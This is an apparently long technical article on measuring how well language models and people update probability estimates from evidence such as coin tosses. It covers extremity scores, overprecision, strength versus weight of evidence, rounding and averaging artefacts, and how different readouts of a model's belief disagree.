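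The extremity score needs a stated reference point, because the same estimate can be conservative relative to one point and extreme relative to another. Suppose the prior for a coin's rate of heads is Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.8, and the coin then lands heads three times in ten flips. The posterior is Beta(11, 9), with a median of about 0.55. An estimate of 0.52 has a posterior CDF value of 0.39. Its extremity score is 0.39 (slightly conservative) when measured from one half, but 0.61 (slightly extreme) when measured from the prior mean. The two scores add up to 1 when the posterior median lies between the reference points, and they are equal when it lies on the same side of both.

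One half is the better reference point for judging whether a model sounds too sure, and the prior is better for judging whether it reacts too strongly to new evidence. If the prior on a coin's rate of heads is uniform, its mean is one half, so the two reference points are the same. If the prompt states an uneven prior, experimenters should report how the estimate compares with each.

### Extreme estimates and overprecision

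An observer can give the right estimate with too much certainty. With a uniform prior and seven heads in ten tosses, the posterior is Beta(8, 4), and its central 90% interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.87. Suppose an observer estimates the rate of heads at 0.676, the posterior median, and gives a 90% interval of 0.60 to 0.75. The estimate has a perfect extremity score of 0.5, but the interval contains only 42% of the posterior probability.

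This error is overprecision, which Benjamin describes as a bias toward beliefs that are too certain. When the unknown is a quantity, overprecision and extremity can each occur without the other. Another observer could estimate the same coin's rate at 0.90, with a 90% interval from 0.50 to 0.98. That estimate is too extreme, since only 1.9% of the posterior lies above it, but the interval is a little wider than the posterior's 90% interval.

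For a single hypothesis, being too extreme and being too sure are largely the same error, because the probability itself expresses the certainty. Someone who answers 0.99 in the chip task makes both errors. For a coin's rate, only an interval or a distribution can reveal overprecision, which is being too sure. "Overconfidence" can mean either error or an overly favourable view of oneself, so Benjamin recommends separate terms.

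### Strength and weight of evidence

Conservatism was not the whole story even in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1971, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that researchers placed far too much trust in results from small samples. Tversky and Griffin, who published their experiments in 1992, proposed that one habit explains both findings: people attend to the strength of evidence and neglect its weight. In a coin experiment, strength is how lopsided the results are, and weight is the number of spins. For their coin with a 3-to-2 bias and equal priors, Bayes' rule gives

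ln(posterior odds) = n × ((h − t)/n) × ln(3/2)

where h and t are the numbers of heads and tails and n is their total. The number of spins cancels, leaving only the surplus of heads, h − t. Three heads in three spins are therefore exactly as good as ten heads in seventeen.

Tversky and Griffin showed twelve such samples to 16 Stanford students and offered a $20 prize for the most accurate answers. Eight of the samples are below, with a slope calculated from each median answer.

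| Heads–tails | Correct probability | Median answer | Log-odds slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.43 |
| 4–1 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| 6–3 | 0.77 | 0.669 | 0.58 |
| 10–7 | 0.77 | 0.595 | 0.32 |
| 5–0 | 0.88 | 0.925 | 1.24 |
| 7–2 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 11–6 | 0.88 | 0.645 | 0.29 |
| 19–14 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The same sixteen students overreacted to short, lopsided samples and underreacted to long, balanced ones. That is a small group, but other experiments found a similar pattern. In one by Kahneman and Tversky, which Benjamin describes, two decks of cards had opposite two-to-one majorities. The median answers after samples of 4–2, 8–4 and 40–20 were 0.68, 0.70 and 0.70, while the correct probability rose from 0.80 to 0.94 to 0.999999. The participants seem to have answered with roughly the sample proportion.

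The students' answers also count against a simpler explanation, that people avoid stating probabilities near 0 or 1. This reluctance would shrink each answer by an amount that depends only on the correct probability, so samples with the same correct probability would receive the same answer. The first four rows of the table share a correct probability, but their answers range from 0.595 to 0.85. Reluctance cannot explain that variation, though it and random error may still contribute to conservatism.

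A regression can estimate how much the students used strength and weight. If reported log odds are proportional to strengthᵃ × nᵇ, a Bayesian has a = 1 and b = 1. The published article gave a = 0.81 and b = 0.31, whereas the 1990 manuscript gave 1.0 and 0.17. Benjamin calculated 1.02 and 0.17 from the published medians, nearly matching the manuscript, but could not establish with Griffin why the article's figures differed. Ten times as many spins with the same share of heads should multiply the log odds by ten, but would multiply the students' log odds by only about 1.5 using the manuscript's figures or 2 using the article's.

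### Weak and strong signals

The same observation can be weak or strong evidence, depending on how well it separates the hypotheses. Tversky and Griffin tested this with 50 students, who saw ten heads in twelve spins and judged how likely it was that the coin landed heads 60% of the time rather than at some other given rate. When the alternative was 50%, the correct answer was 0.80 and the median answer was 0.85, a slope of 1.26. When the alternative was 25%, the correct answer rose to 0.999 but the median answer rose only to 0.90, a slope of 0.29.

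Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, suspected that earlier experiments had found so much conservatism because their signals were strong. In the comparable single-draw experiments they surveyed, the draw was always at least 60% likely to point to the right bag. They gave 500 people a single card from one of two decks and varied the signal strength much more widely. Participants underreacted to strong signals, as in the earlier work, but overreacted when the card was less than 60% likely to point to the right deck. They treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were, which is a small error in probability terms. For example, if a card justifies a belief of 0.52, doubling its strength gives 0.54.

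Their explanation is that people usually know which way to move but are unsure how far. They make a rough guess at the signal's strength and shade it toward a typical value, which makes weak signals look stronger and strong signals look weaker. In one version of the model, a signal with true strength S, measured as the size of its log likelihood ratio, has an average perceived strength of

k × S^β, with β between 0 and 1

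With equal priors, the slope for a person who perceives exactly this strength is k × S^(β−1), which falls as the signal gets stronger. For example, if k is 1 and β is 0.5, the slope is 2 at a strength of 0.25, 1 at a strength of 1, and 0.5 at a strength of 4. This person's estimates are too extreme after weak signals and too conservative after strong ones. An experiment that used only weak or only strong signals would miss this pattern, so a test of a language model should cover both and report the slope at each strength.

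The pattern also appeared outside card games. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a game went on. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence about the result, and underreacted to baskets in the last. The researchers also examined about 260,000 sporting events on a betting market and roughly twenty years of prices for stock-index options. Nobody can calculate the correct posterior in those markets, so they compared the squared changes in belief with the fall in uncertainty, which should be equal on average. Beliefs moved too much when the outcome was far off, but this excess disappeared or reversed close to the outcome.

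Signal strength does not explain every case. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) notes that people mostly underreact when they infer a hidden state in an experiment, but mostly overreact when surveys ask them to forecast economic and financial variables. The model in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) predicts overreaction in complex environments, where people attend to only part of the problem. In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026), people who neglect one feature overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Neglecting several features at once can make them too sensitive to another feature, so that they overreact to weak and strong signals alike.

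## Which statistical effects can pass for extremity or conservatism?

The number of tosses, the shape of the posterior, random error, rounding and the experimenter's method of averaging can each make a language model look extreme or conservative even when it weighs the evidence correctly. An experimenter can calculate the size of most of these effects in advance, or choose items that avoid them.

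### Sample size

An estimate of 0.55 has an extremity score of 0.191 after seven heads in ten tosses but about 0.001 after seventy heads in a hundred, mostly because the posterior is about a third as wide after a hundred tosses.

A test that mixes short and long sequences can therefore give misleading results. The table shows a model whose estimates are always five percentage points closer to 50% than the posterior mean.

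| Evidence | Posterior mean | Estimate | Extremity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.667 | 0.617 | 0.337 |
| 70 heads in 100 | 0.696 | 0.646 | 0.137 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.0004 |

The model's error is the same in every row, although the scores alone make it look increasingly conservative. In the coin test of Samanta and colleagues, the model makes a prediction after each of 100 tosses, so its early and late answers would score differently even if its error stayed the same. Reporting scores separately for each sample size, with the raw error beside them, solves this problem.

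### Skew and the choice of estimate

Neither the posterior mean nor the mode scores exactly one half, and the gap between their scores widens as the evidence becomes more lopsided. With a uniform prior, the mode is the observed share of heads, so the last column also gives the score of a model that reports that share.

| Evidence | Score of the mean | Score of the mode |
|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
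| 9 heads in 10 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 10 heads in 10 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 70 heads in 100 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

These departures from one half are mostly small, but they are always in the same direction. An ideal observer who reports the mean on fifty such items scores below one half on all of them. A sign test counts only how many scores fall on each side, so its result would look like overwhelming evidence of conservatism.

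When the question is about the next toss, comparing each score with the posterior mean's score on the same item avoids this mistake. After ten heads in ten tosses, for example, the right answer is the posterior mean, 0.917, which scores 0.38. A model that answers 0.939, the posterior median, scores 0.5, but its answer is slightly too high.

### Random error

Random error distorts a model's average answer most near the ends of the probability scale. Suppose the correct answer is 0.95 and the model errs by ten percentage points, up or down with equal chance. Half of its answers are 0.85. The other half would be 1.05, but the scale stops at 1, so they become 1.00. The average is 0.925, which looks conservative. The same errors would average out if the correct answer were 0.60.

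*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) derives a related effect for an observer who estimates a probability from a noisy internal impression of it. If the noise is equally large across the scale, Bayesian estimates shift toward one half, most strongly at 0 and 1.

In psychology, studies of belief revision, such as the poker-chip experiments, generally found people too conservative, while studies of calibration generally found them overconfident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data by grouping the answers in two ways. Researchers on belief revision group answers by the correct probability and average the reported probabilities, whereas researchers on calibration group them by the reported probability and count how often the events happened.

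A small example shows how noise alone can do this. A forecaster judges 500 events, 100 each with a correct probability of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The forecaster's private judgment is always right, but noise raises a quarter of the reports by 0.2 and lowers another quarter by 0.2. Reports that would fall below 0.1 or rise above 0.9 stay unchanged.

The forecaster reports 0.9 for 75 of the 100 events with a correct probability of 0.9, and 0.7 for the other 25. The average report for these events is 0.85, so the forecaster looks conservative. The forecaster also reports 0.9 for 25 events with a correct probability of 0.7. On average, 85 of the 100 events given a report of 0.9 happen, so the forecaster also looks overconfident.

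Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, attribute both patterns to reversion to the mean. A very high report is usually high partly by chance, so the correct probability behind it tends to be lower. The apparent conservatism also requires errors that don't average to zero, which happens in the example because the scale has an upper limit. If the errors did average to zero for events with a correct probability of 0.9, the average report for those events would be 0.9, and only the apparent overconfidence would remain.

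Harvey (1997) objected that those who attributed overconfidence to random error seemed to mean something quite different by "overconfidence" from what psychologists had set out to explain. Ariely and colleagues hold that random error at least adds to apparent overconfidence, but leave open whether random error causes it.

A comparison with a reference posterior groups answers by the correct probability, as the belief-revision studies did. Noise near the ends of the scale therefore pushes average reports toward conservatism. Because this noise can't make an average report too extreme, an average that is too extreme is stronger evidence of a real bias than one that is too conservative by the same amount.

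### Repeated answers and averages

An experimenter can measure the noise by asking a model the same question many times. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2, all now several generations old, for the probabilities of weather and political events in 2025, such as rain in England on a random day. They repeated each prompt five times at a temperature of 1, where the model samples from its learned probabilities. The answers varied most when their average was near one half and least when it was near 0 or 1. Larger models' answers varied less. Nobody could calculate a correct posterior for these events, so the experiment measured consistency rather than accuracy.

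Zhu and Griffiths compared two explanations that psychologists had developed for the same pattern in people. Both assume that a judge draws N mental samples of whether the event happens. In the first, noise corrupts some of the samples. In the second, called the Bayesian Sampler, the judge reads the samples correctly but combines them with a Beta(β, β) prior, which pulls the average judgment of an event with underlying probability θ to

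(Nθ + β) ÷ (N + 2β)

With ten samples, β = 1 and θ = 0.95, the Bayesian Sampler's average judgment is 0.875. The noise explanation gives the same average if the judge misreads one sample in twelve, because 0.95 × 11/12 + 0.05 × 1/12 is also 0.875. Under both explanations, averaging thousands of repeated answers would still give 0.875 rather than 0.95. The models' answers did not clearly support one explanation over the other, though Zhu and Griffiths preferred the Bayesian Sampler on theoretical grounds.

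Averaging removes scatter but not necessarily bias. Ariely and colleagues point out that repeated estimates from one human judge converge on that judge's expected response, which may not be well calibrated. When judges have independent information, the average of their estimates becomes more informative as more judges are added. Repeated answers to one prompt resemble estimates from a single judge because they all rest on the same tosses. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) notes that repetition also does not correct a faulty conversion from a model's word probabilities to its beliefs, since each repeat reproduces the mistake.

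The order of averaging and scoring also matters. For both models below, the correct answer is 0.95 (log odds 2.944), and each model alternates between two answers.

| Answers | Slope of the average answer | Average of the two slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.875 and 0.981 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 0.92 and 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

The first model's errors are symmetric in log odds, so it appears exactly right if its answers are averaged in log odds and conservative if they are averaged as probabilities. The second model's errors are symmetric in probability, so it appears too extreme if its answers are averaged in log odds and exactly right if they are averaged as probabilities. Averaging answers before computing the extremity score can also hide large errors. After seventy heads in a hundred tosses, a model that alternates between 0.60 and 0.79 has an average answer of 0.695, which scores about 0.48, while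 its single answers score about 0.02 and 0.99. An experimenter should choose the averaging method before seeing the answers and report the spread of single answers alongside any average.

### Rounding

Stated probabilities cluster on a few round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer test questions and state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 most often said 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro said 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. The models were rating their confidence in an answer, so the clustering may be weaker when a model calculates a probability from evidence, such as the bias of a coin from its flips.

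After seven heads in ten tosses, the correct answer is 0.667. Rounding it to 0.7 gives a score of 0.570, and rounding it to the nearest quarter, 0.75, gives 0.713. The same shift in an answer changes the score more after more tosses. Rounding to the nearest five percentage points moves an answer by at most 0.025. If a coin lands heads about 70% of the time and an observer would otherwise report the posterior median, an upward shift of 0.025 raises the score from 0.5 to about 0.57 after ten tosses, 0.71 after a hundred and 0.96 after a thousand.

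The log-odds slope is most sensitive to rounding when the evidence is very weak or very strong. If the correct answer is 0.52, rounding it to 0.50 gives a slope of 0. In the card experiment with a sample of 40–20, the correct probability was 0.999999. Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly but never reported a probability above 0.99 would have a slope of 0.33, which an experimenter could mistake for severe conservatism.

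Choosing items whose correct answers are round numbers would prevent these errors, but a model that outputs 95% by default would look perfect on an item whose correct answer is 0.95. It is better to spread the correct answers over many values, most of them not round, and to check whether the model's answers change when they should.

### Answers of exactly 0 or 1

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* replicates a 2019 experiment by Cao and colleagues and shows the effect of a model treating a rare event as impossible. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet read about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. They estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, then estimated again after learning that one of them had recently performed surgery. They also estimated the percentages of doctors and of nurses who perform surgery, which the experimenters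 used to calculate the posterior.

The models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0% in 99% to 100% of trials. This makes the likelihood ratio infinite and the calculated posterior 100% whatever the prior, so every error counts as conservative. Some sets of answers did not vary. When Claude gave the percentages first, all 210 of its later estimates were exactly 100%, but when it gave them last, its median estimate was 95%. The experimenters had planned to use t-tests, which compare averages, but switched to rank-based tests. They also ran the t-tests, which led to the same conclusions.

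Rank tests can handle the lack of variation, but they do not make the reference figure more reliable. Claude's median prior was about 0.67 that the man was the doctor, leaving 0.33 for the woman. If Claude had said that 30% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery, the likelihood ratio would have been 30, and the posterior that a woman who performed surgery is the doctor would have been 0.94. This change of one percentage point in a stated likelihood would make an answer of 0.95 slightly too high instead of five points too low.

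Another common remedy is to replace answers of 0 and 1 with nearby values before taking log odds, but the slope then depends on the values chosen. In the poker-chip task, where the correct answer is 0.967, an answer of 1 gives a slope of 1.56 if the experimenter replaces it with 0.995, and 2.04 with 0.999. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, limits answers to between 0.5% and 99.5% when calculating the slope, and also reports the error of the original answers. The correct answers in Jhang's base-rate problems run from 8% to 87%, so the limits never alter a correct answer.

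Those problems also had a different kind of ceiling. In Jhang's trial run, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-120b and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash were already so accurate that asking differently could reduce their error only slightly. Jhang therefore treated the main results on these problems as descriptive. A lack of improvement on problems like these is weak evidence about whether asking differently would help on harder ones.

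### Errors that cancel and errors that repeat

Averaging signed errors across models can hide errors in opposite directions. In the coin test of Samanta and colleagues, smaller Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models often gave estimates too close to the middle, while larger ones often gave estimates too close to 0 or 1. The average signed error over all the models could therefore be close to zero. Reporting each model's results separately or reporting the absolute error keeps these errors visible.

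Items that share data create the opposite problem, because they can make one mistake look like many. For example, a model might misread a single early tail as a head and then update perfectly. With a uniform prior, its estimate is too high by 1/12 after ten tosses and by 1/102 after a hundred. If heads outnumber tails throughout, the model is too extreme on all 91 items from the tenth toss to the hundredth. A test that treated these items as independent would find a consistent bias, even though the model made only one mistake.

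Resampling whole sequences instead of single answers gives a realistic margin of error. Jhang resamples scenarios 5,000 times, each time keeping all the items built from one scenario together.

### A simulated ideal observer as the baseline

Several of these effects usually occur together, so correcting for them one at a time is difficult. The experimenter can instead simulate an observer who knows the exact posterior. This observer receives the same items as the model and answers each with the posterior mean. The experimenter adds random error like that in the model's repeated answers, rounds the results to the values that the model uses, and applies the same limits, parsing rules and averaging. Repeating the simulation many times gives the range of scores that an unbiased observer would produce.

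Even without random error, the baseline can be far from 1. The next table uses the coins that land heads 70% and 30% of the time. The simulated observer rounds its estimates to the nearest five percentage points, and the experimenter replaces any estimate of 1 with 0.995.

| Surplus of heads | Correct probability | Answer after rounding and limits | Baseline slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
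| 2 | 0.845 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.994 | 0.995 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.995 | 0.62 |

A model that answers 0.90 after a surplus of four heads has a slope of 0.65, while the ideal observer's baseline slope is 0.87. Rounding could therefore explain a little over a third of the model's shortfall from 1, and the rest needs another explanation. After a surplus of ten heads, a slope of 0.62 is not evidence of conservatism, because the ideal observer has the same slope.

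The experimenter must centre the simulated error on the correct answer. If it is centred on the model's own average, the simulation reproduces any bias the model has, and that bias is then mistaken for a statistical effect. The size of the error should also vary along the scale, given the pattern Zhu and Griffiths found. The limits of the scale have already compressed the spread of the model's answers near 0 and 1, so the experimenter should check that the simulated answers, after rounding, are as spread out as the real ones.

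The simulation should also include missing answers, since they may not be random. In one of Jhang's later experiments, all four unusable replies came from gpt-oss-120b, which stopped partway through long fraction arithmetic. A single missing answer affected the result in a test of hindsight with Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low setting. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one raised the measured shift by 1.64 percentage points, with an interval from 0.09 to 3.24, but this analysis left out one of the 90 scenarios because an answer was missing. When Jhang filled the gap with the least favourable value, the estimate fell to 1.14 and the interval included zero.

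## Does the way a model is asked change the belief that is measured?

Suppose a model has seen seven heads in ten tosses. It puts a probability of 0.95 on "heads" as the next word, but answers "67%" when asked how probable heads is. Under the Beta(8, 4) posterior, 0.95 has an extremity score of 0.998 and 0.67 has a score of 0.48, so the model looks very extreme judged by its next-word probability and almost exactly right judged by its stated answer. Experiments have found similar gaps in real models.

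### Four readouts

A readout is a way to measure a model's belief. The first kind uses the probabilities the model computes for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The experimenter ends the prompt where the answer belongs and reads off the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". This takes only one run of the model, and the result has no sampling noise.

These probabilities are informative only if the valid answers together receive a large share of the total probability. If "heads" has 0.20 and "tails" has 0.10, most of the probability is on other words, and the 2 to 1 ratio may mean little. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) add up the common spellings of each answer and treat a combined share above about 0.75 as high enough to interpret. In their problems about coloured marbles, models without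 instruction training put only 30% to 54% of the probability on the two colours. Answers of several tokens are harder to compare because multiplying the token probabilities penalizes longer answers, a drawback noted in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025).

Any model can state a probability as a number, such as "67%", and can reason before giving it. The drawbacks are rounding and variation between repeated answers.

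With repeated sampling, the experimenter asks the model for an outcome, heads or tails, many times and counts the answers. If the model answers directly at a temperature of 1, the share of heads approaches the token probability, so this method has the same weaknesses as token probabilities and adds sampling error. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared repeated sampling with stated probabilities for travel destinations. Three hundred requests for a single destination produced two different destinations, while one request for a whole distribution produced 35.

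An experimenter can also infer a model's belief from its actions. A ticket that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the coin lands heads is a good purchase only for someone who thinks heads is more than 60% likely. Offering the ticket at different prices narrows down the model's belief, provided the model is trying to make money.

Researchers disagree about which readout is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study that favours stated confidence, another that favours token probabilities for less common questions, and a third that favours agreement among sampled answers. It finds that the best readout can change with the details of the comparison, even when the answers stay the same. Those studies measured outcome calibration, so the best readout by that measure might not be the closest to a posterior.

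### The marble test

A model is told that a bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and that Tommy takes one without looking. It then completes a sentence with the marble's colour. The correct probability of red is 99/197, or 50.3%, but GPT-4o put 99.7% on red, according to Kensho's article *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025).

The 99.7% may reflect GPT-4o's choice of the best guess rather than a belief that red was almost certain. Someone who earns a point for each correct guess should always guess red, since it is very slightly more likely. A model that completes the sentence with its best guess will therefore put nearly all its probability on red, even if it would answer 50% when asked for the chance of red.

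Lovering and colleagues nevertheless count the result as a failure, because they had instructed the chat models to match their output probabilities to the numbers in the prompt. They also point out that a model used by many people could always recommend the same restaurant out of hundreds of equally good ones. This is a fair criticism of the model's outputs, but it doesn't show what probability the model would give if asked for one.

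Newer models answered differently. Kensho ran 10,000 new problems on each of several models. GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched off, always picked the more numerous colour, while GPT-4.1-mini almost always picked the colour listed first. In a coin test, a model that answered like GPT-5.2 would put nearly all its probability on heads whenever there had been more heads than tails. It would look too extreme after almost any evidence, even if it had weighed the tosses well.

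### Rotating the options

Experimenters can reduce the effect of order by rotating the options, so that each one appears equally often in each position, and then averaging the answers. Two options need two prompts and four options need four, with every option moving one place between prompts. Lovering and colleagues ran all 55 of their colour pairs in both orders.

Rotating the order of the options and averaging the log odds fully removes the effect of position if position adds a fixed amount to the log odds. Suppose a model's belief in an option is 0.70, and listing the option first raises its log odds by 1.5, while listing it second lowers them by 1.5. The two readings are 0.91 and 0.34. Averaging their log odds recovers 0.70, but averaging the probabilities gives 0.63, which looks conservative.

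Averaging over rotated orders does not remove other order effects. When purple came before white, GPT-4o-mini put nearly all its probability on purple, regardless of how many marbles there were of each colour. When white came first, it picked the more numerous colour in 99 of 100 problems. With 20 purple marbles and 80 white ones, the correct probability of purple is 0.2 but the rotated average would be about 0.5, so the model would look conservative. With 80 purple and 20 white, the correct probability is 0.8 but the average would be about 1, so the same model would look extreme.

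A model that always picks the first option averages 0.5 across the two option orders on every problem, which could be mistaken for extreme caution. Experimenters should therefore report the answers for each order as well as the average, and check that the average changes with the evidence. A model may also prefer the word "heads" to "tails", so a coin test needs a control that swaps every head and tail in the sequence.

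### The same tosses as a record and as counts

Li and colleagues varied both how they read out the models' beliefs and how they presented the evidence. They told nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, that a coin had an unknown but fixed probability of heads. They then gave the models either the full sequence of tosses, as a string of H's and T's, or only the counts of heads and tails.

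The experimenters measured the model's belief in two ways. The continuation is the probability the model assigns to H rather than T after the words "Next outcome:". The estimate is the model's answer to a question, either the probability that the next toss lands heads or the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, divided by one hundred. An ideal observer with a uniform prior would give the same probability by every method. After 48 heads in 64 tosses, that probability is 49/66, or 0.742, whether the observer saw the individual tosses or only the counts.

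Li and colleagues then calculated the slope of each readout against the share of heads in the evidence. This slope is on the probability scale, unlike the log-odds slope. For 64 tosses, the ideal value is 64/66, or 0.97. A slope of 0 means the readout did not change with the evidence, and a slope well above 1 means it differed too much between coins. The table covers the six models the researchers ran themselves, and a dash marks a readout they could not use.

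| Model | Continuation after record | Expected count after record | Expected count after summary | Next toss after record | Next toss after summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 0.66 | 1.02 |
| Gemma-3-12B | – | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Gemma-3-27B | – | – | 1.04 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.38 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.03 |
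| Qwen3-32B | – | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.99 |

When the share of heads in the record rises from 25% to 75%, Llama-3.1-8B's estimate rises by 37 percentage points if measured by its continuation, but by only one point if measured by its expected count. Qwen3.8-27B's continuation exaggerates the differences between coins, while its answer to the next-toss question understates them, so an experimenter could call the model extreme or conservative depending on which of the two they used.

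Part of the difference comes from counting. A summary gives the counts the model needs, whereas a record has to be counted first. After Qwen3-8B wrote out a count of the heads, the slope of its expected count rose from 0.20 to 0.96. A low slope after a record can therefore reflect trouble with counting rather than conservative updating. Exact counting is not always necessary for a high slope, since Qwen3.8-27B counted the heads correctly in only 7% of cases but still had a slope of 0.97.

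The model's estimate and its continuation differed most when the prompt plainly stated the coin's rate. When the prompt reported a source's figure for the probability of heads, Llama-3.1-8B's estimate changed with the figure with a slope of 0.99, and its continuation with a slope of 0.01. Minor rewording also changed the expected count of heads. Across four wordings of the same record, the count differed by an average of 5.1 heads per hundred for Qwen3-8B and 0.7 for Llama-3.1-8B.

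### Content and weight

The slopes above describe the content of a belief, meaning the model's current prediction. Li and colleagues measured the belief's weight, in units of new tosses, by adding more tosses and reading the model's prediction again.

Suppose the old evidence is n tosses with a share π of heads, and the new evidence is m tosses with a share κ. With a uniform prior, the probability of heads is then

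p = (1 + nπ + mκ) ÷ (n + m + 2)

This is a straight-line function of both shares. The slope on the old share, a, is n/(n + m + 2), and the slope on the new share, S, is m/(n + m + 2). Dividing one by the other removes the common denominator and leaves n/m, so multiplying by m gives the number of old tosses:

w = m × a/S = n

With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the slopes are a = 64/82, or 0.78, and S = 16/82, or 0.195. The weight is 16 × 0.78/0.195, which is 64. To find a language model's weight, the experimenters vary both shares, fit the two slopes to its answers and apply the same formula. A model that moves its estimates half as far as it should has slopes of 0.39 and 0.0975. Its weight is still 64, so it balances old and new evidence correctly even though its current estimates are conservative.

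The nine models treated 64 tosses as equivalent to between 20 and 53 tosses when given a record of them, and to between 9 and 151 when given a summary. The question asked also affected the results, as these five models show.

| Model | Expected count: record | Expected count: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
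| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones. When Li and colleagues moved the next-toss question from the start of the model's reply to the end of the user's message, Qwen3-235B's weight for the record fell from 28 to 16, and its weight for the summary rose from 32 to 44.

Two nearly identical estimates can therefore change by different amounts after the same new evidence. The researchers paired records and summaries of 64 tosses that had produced next-toss estimates within two percentage points of each other, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models in the first table, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based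 on the summary, and in Qwen3-32B the two moved by about the same amount.

The differences almost disappeared when three of the models reasoned before answering the next-toss question. They wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and calculated an answer from the total. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 tosses, whether the models saw a record or a summary, compared with 17 to 30 for a record and 16 to 107 for a summary without reasoning. The models sometimes miscounted a record, and their answer then usually matched the wrong count. A reasoned answer therefore reflects the model's belief given the counts it wrote, which may differ from the tosses it saw.

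Li and colleagues also tested three proprietary models, using only the numbers the models stated. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Sol gave a weight of 67 to 72 to a record of 64 tosses and a weight of 39 to 49 to a summary. Gemini 4 Argon's weights were 58 to 64. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning cannot be switched off, gave both forms a weight of 66. Therefore, not every newer model has the large discrepancies found in the open-weight models.

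Their explanation is that the open-weight models reconstruct the weight of the evidence behind a belief from the text each time they answer, rather than storing a tally of it. After Llama-3.1-8B had processed a full 64-toss record, they hid the first 48 outcomes from the later steps of the calculation. The continuation kept 34% of its slope and 29% of its weight.

The researchers also altered the internal activations of two 8-billion-parameter models so that they made the prediction they would have made from a different record of tosses. Sixteen new tosses removed most of the altered belief, while an irrelevant passage of the same length left it in place. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, a similar alteration lasted at least as long as a belief formed from real tosses, so the explanation may not apply equally to all models.

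### Asking in one conversation or several

Filbry and colleagues tested three requirements for consistent probabilities on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B, using ten scenarios for each. The probabilities of an event and its complement must sum to one, a narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that contains it, and two descriptions of the same event must receive the same probability.

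When asked each question in a separate conversation, Gemini gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. Someone who bought a bet paying $1 on each outcome at those prices would spend $1.05 and get back exactly $1, a guaranteed loss called a Dutch book. Gemini also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas on a certain date and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%, even though the second outcome implies the first.

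For almost every combination of model and requirement, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation. When the questions came in a single conversation, the number of scenarios with a violation fell to 3 of 30 for Gemini and 1 of 30 for Gemma.

The high rate across conversations does not by itself show that the models held seriously inconsistent beliefs, because the researchers counted any deviation, however small, and sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7. Suppose a model's typical answers are 30% and 70%, which sum to 100%, but each answer independently has a 20% chance of being five points too high and a 20% chance of being five points too low. The two answers will fail to sum to 100% in 56% of cases. Noise this small can't easily explain the 20-point reversal about the Donbas, so the size of each violation matters. One pair of descriptions was also not quite equivalent, since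 a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

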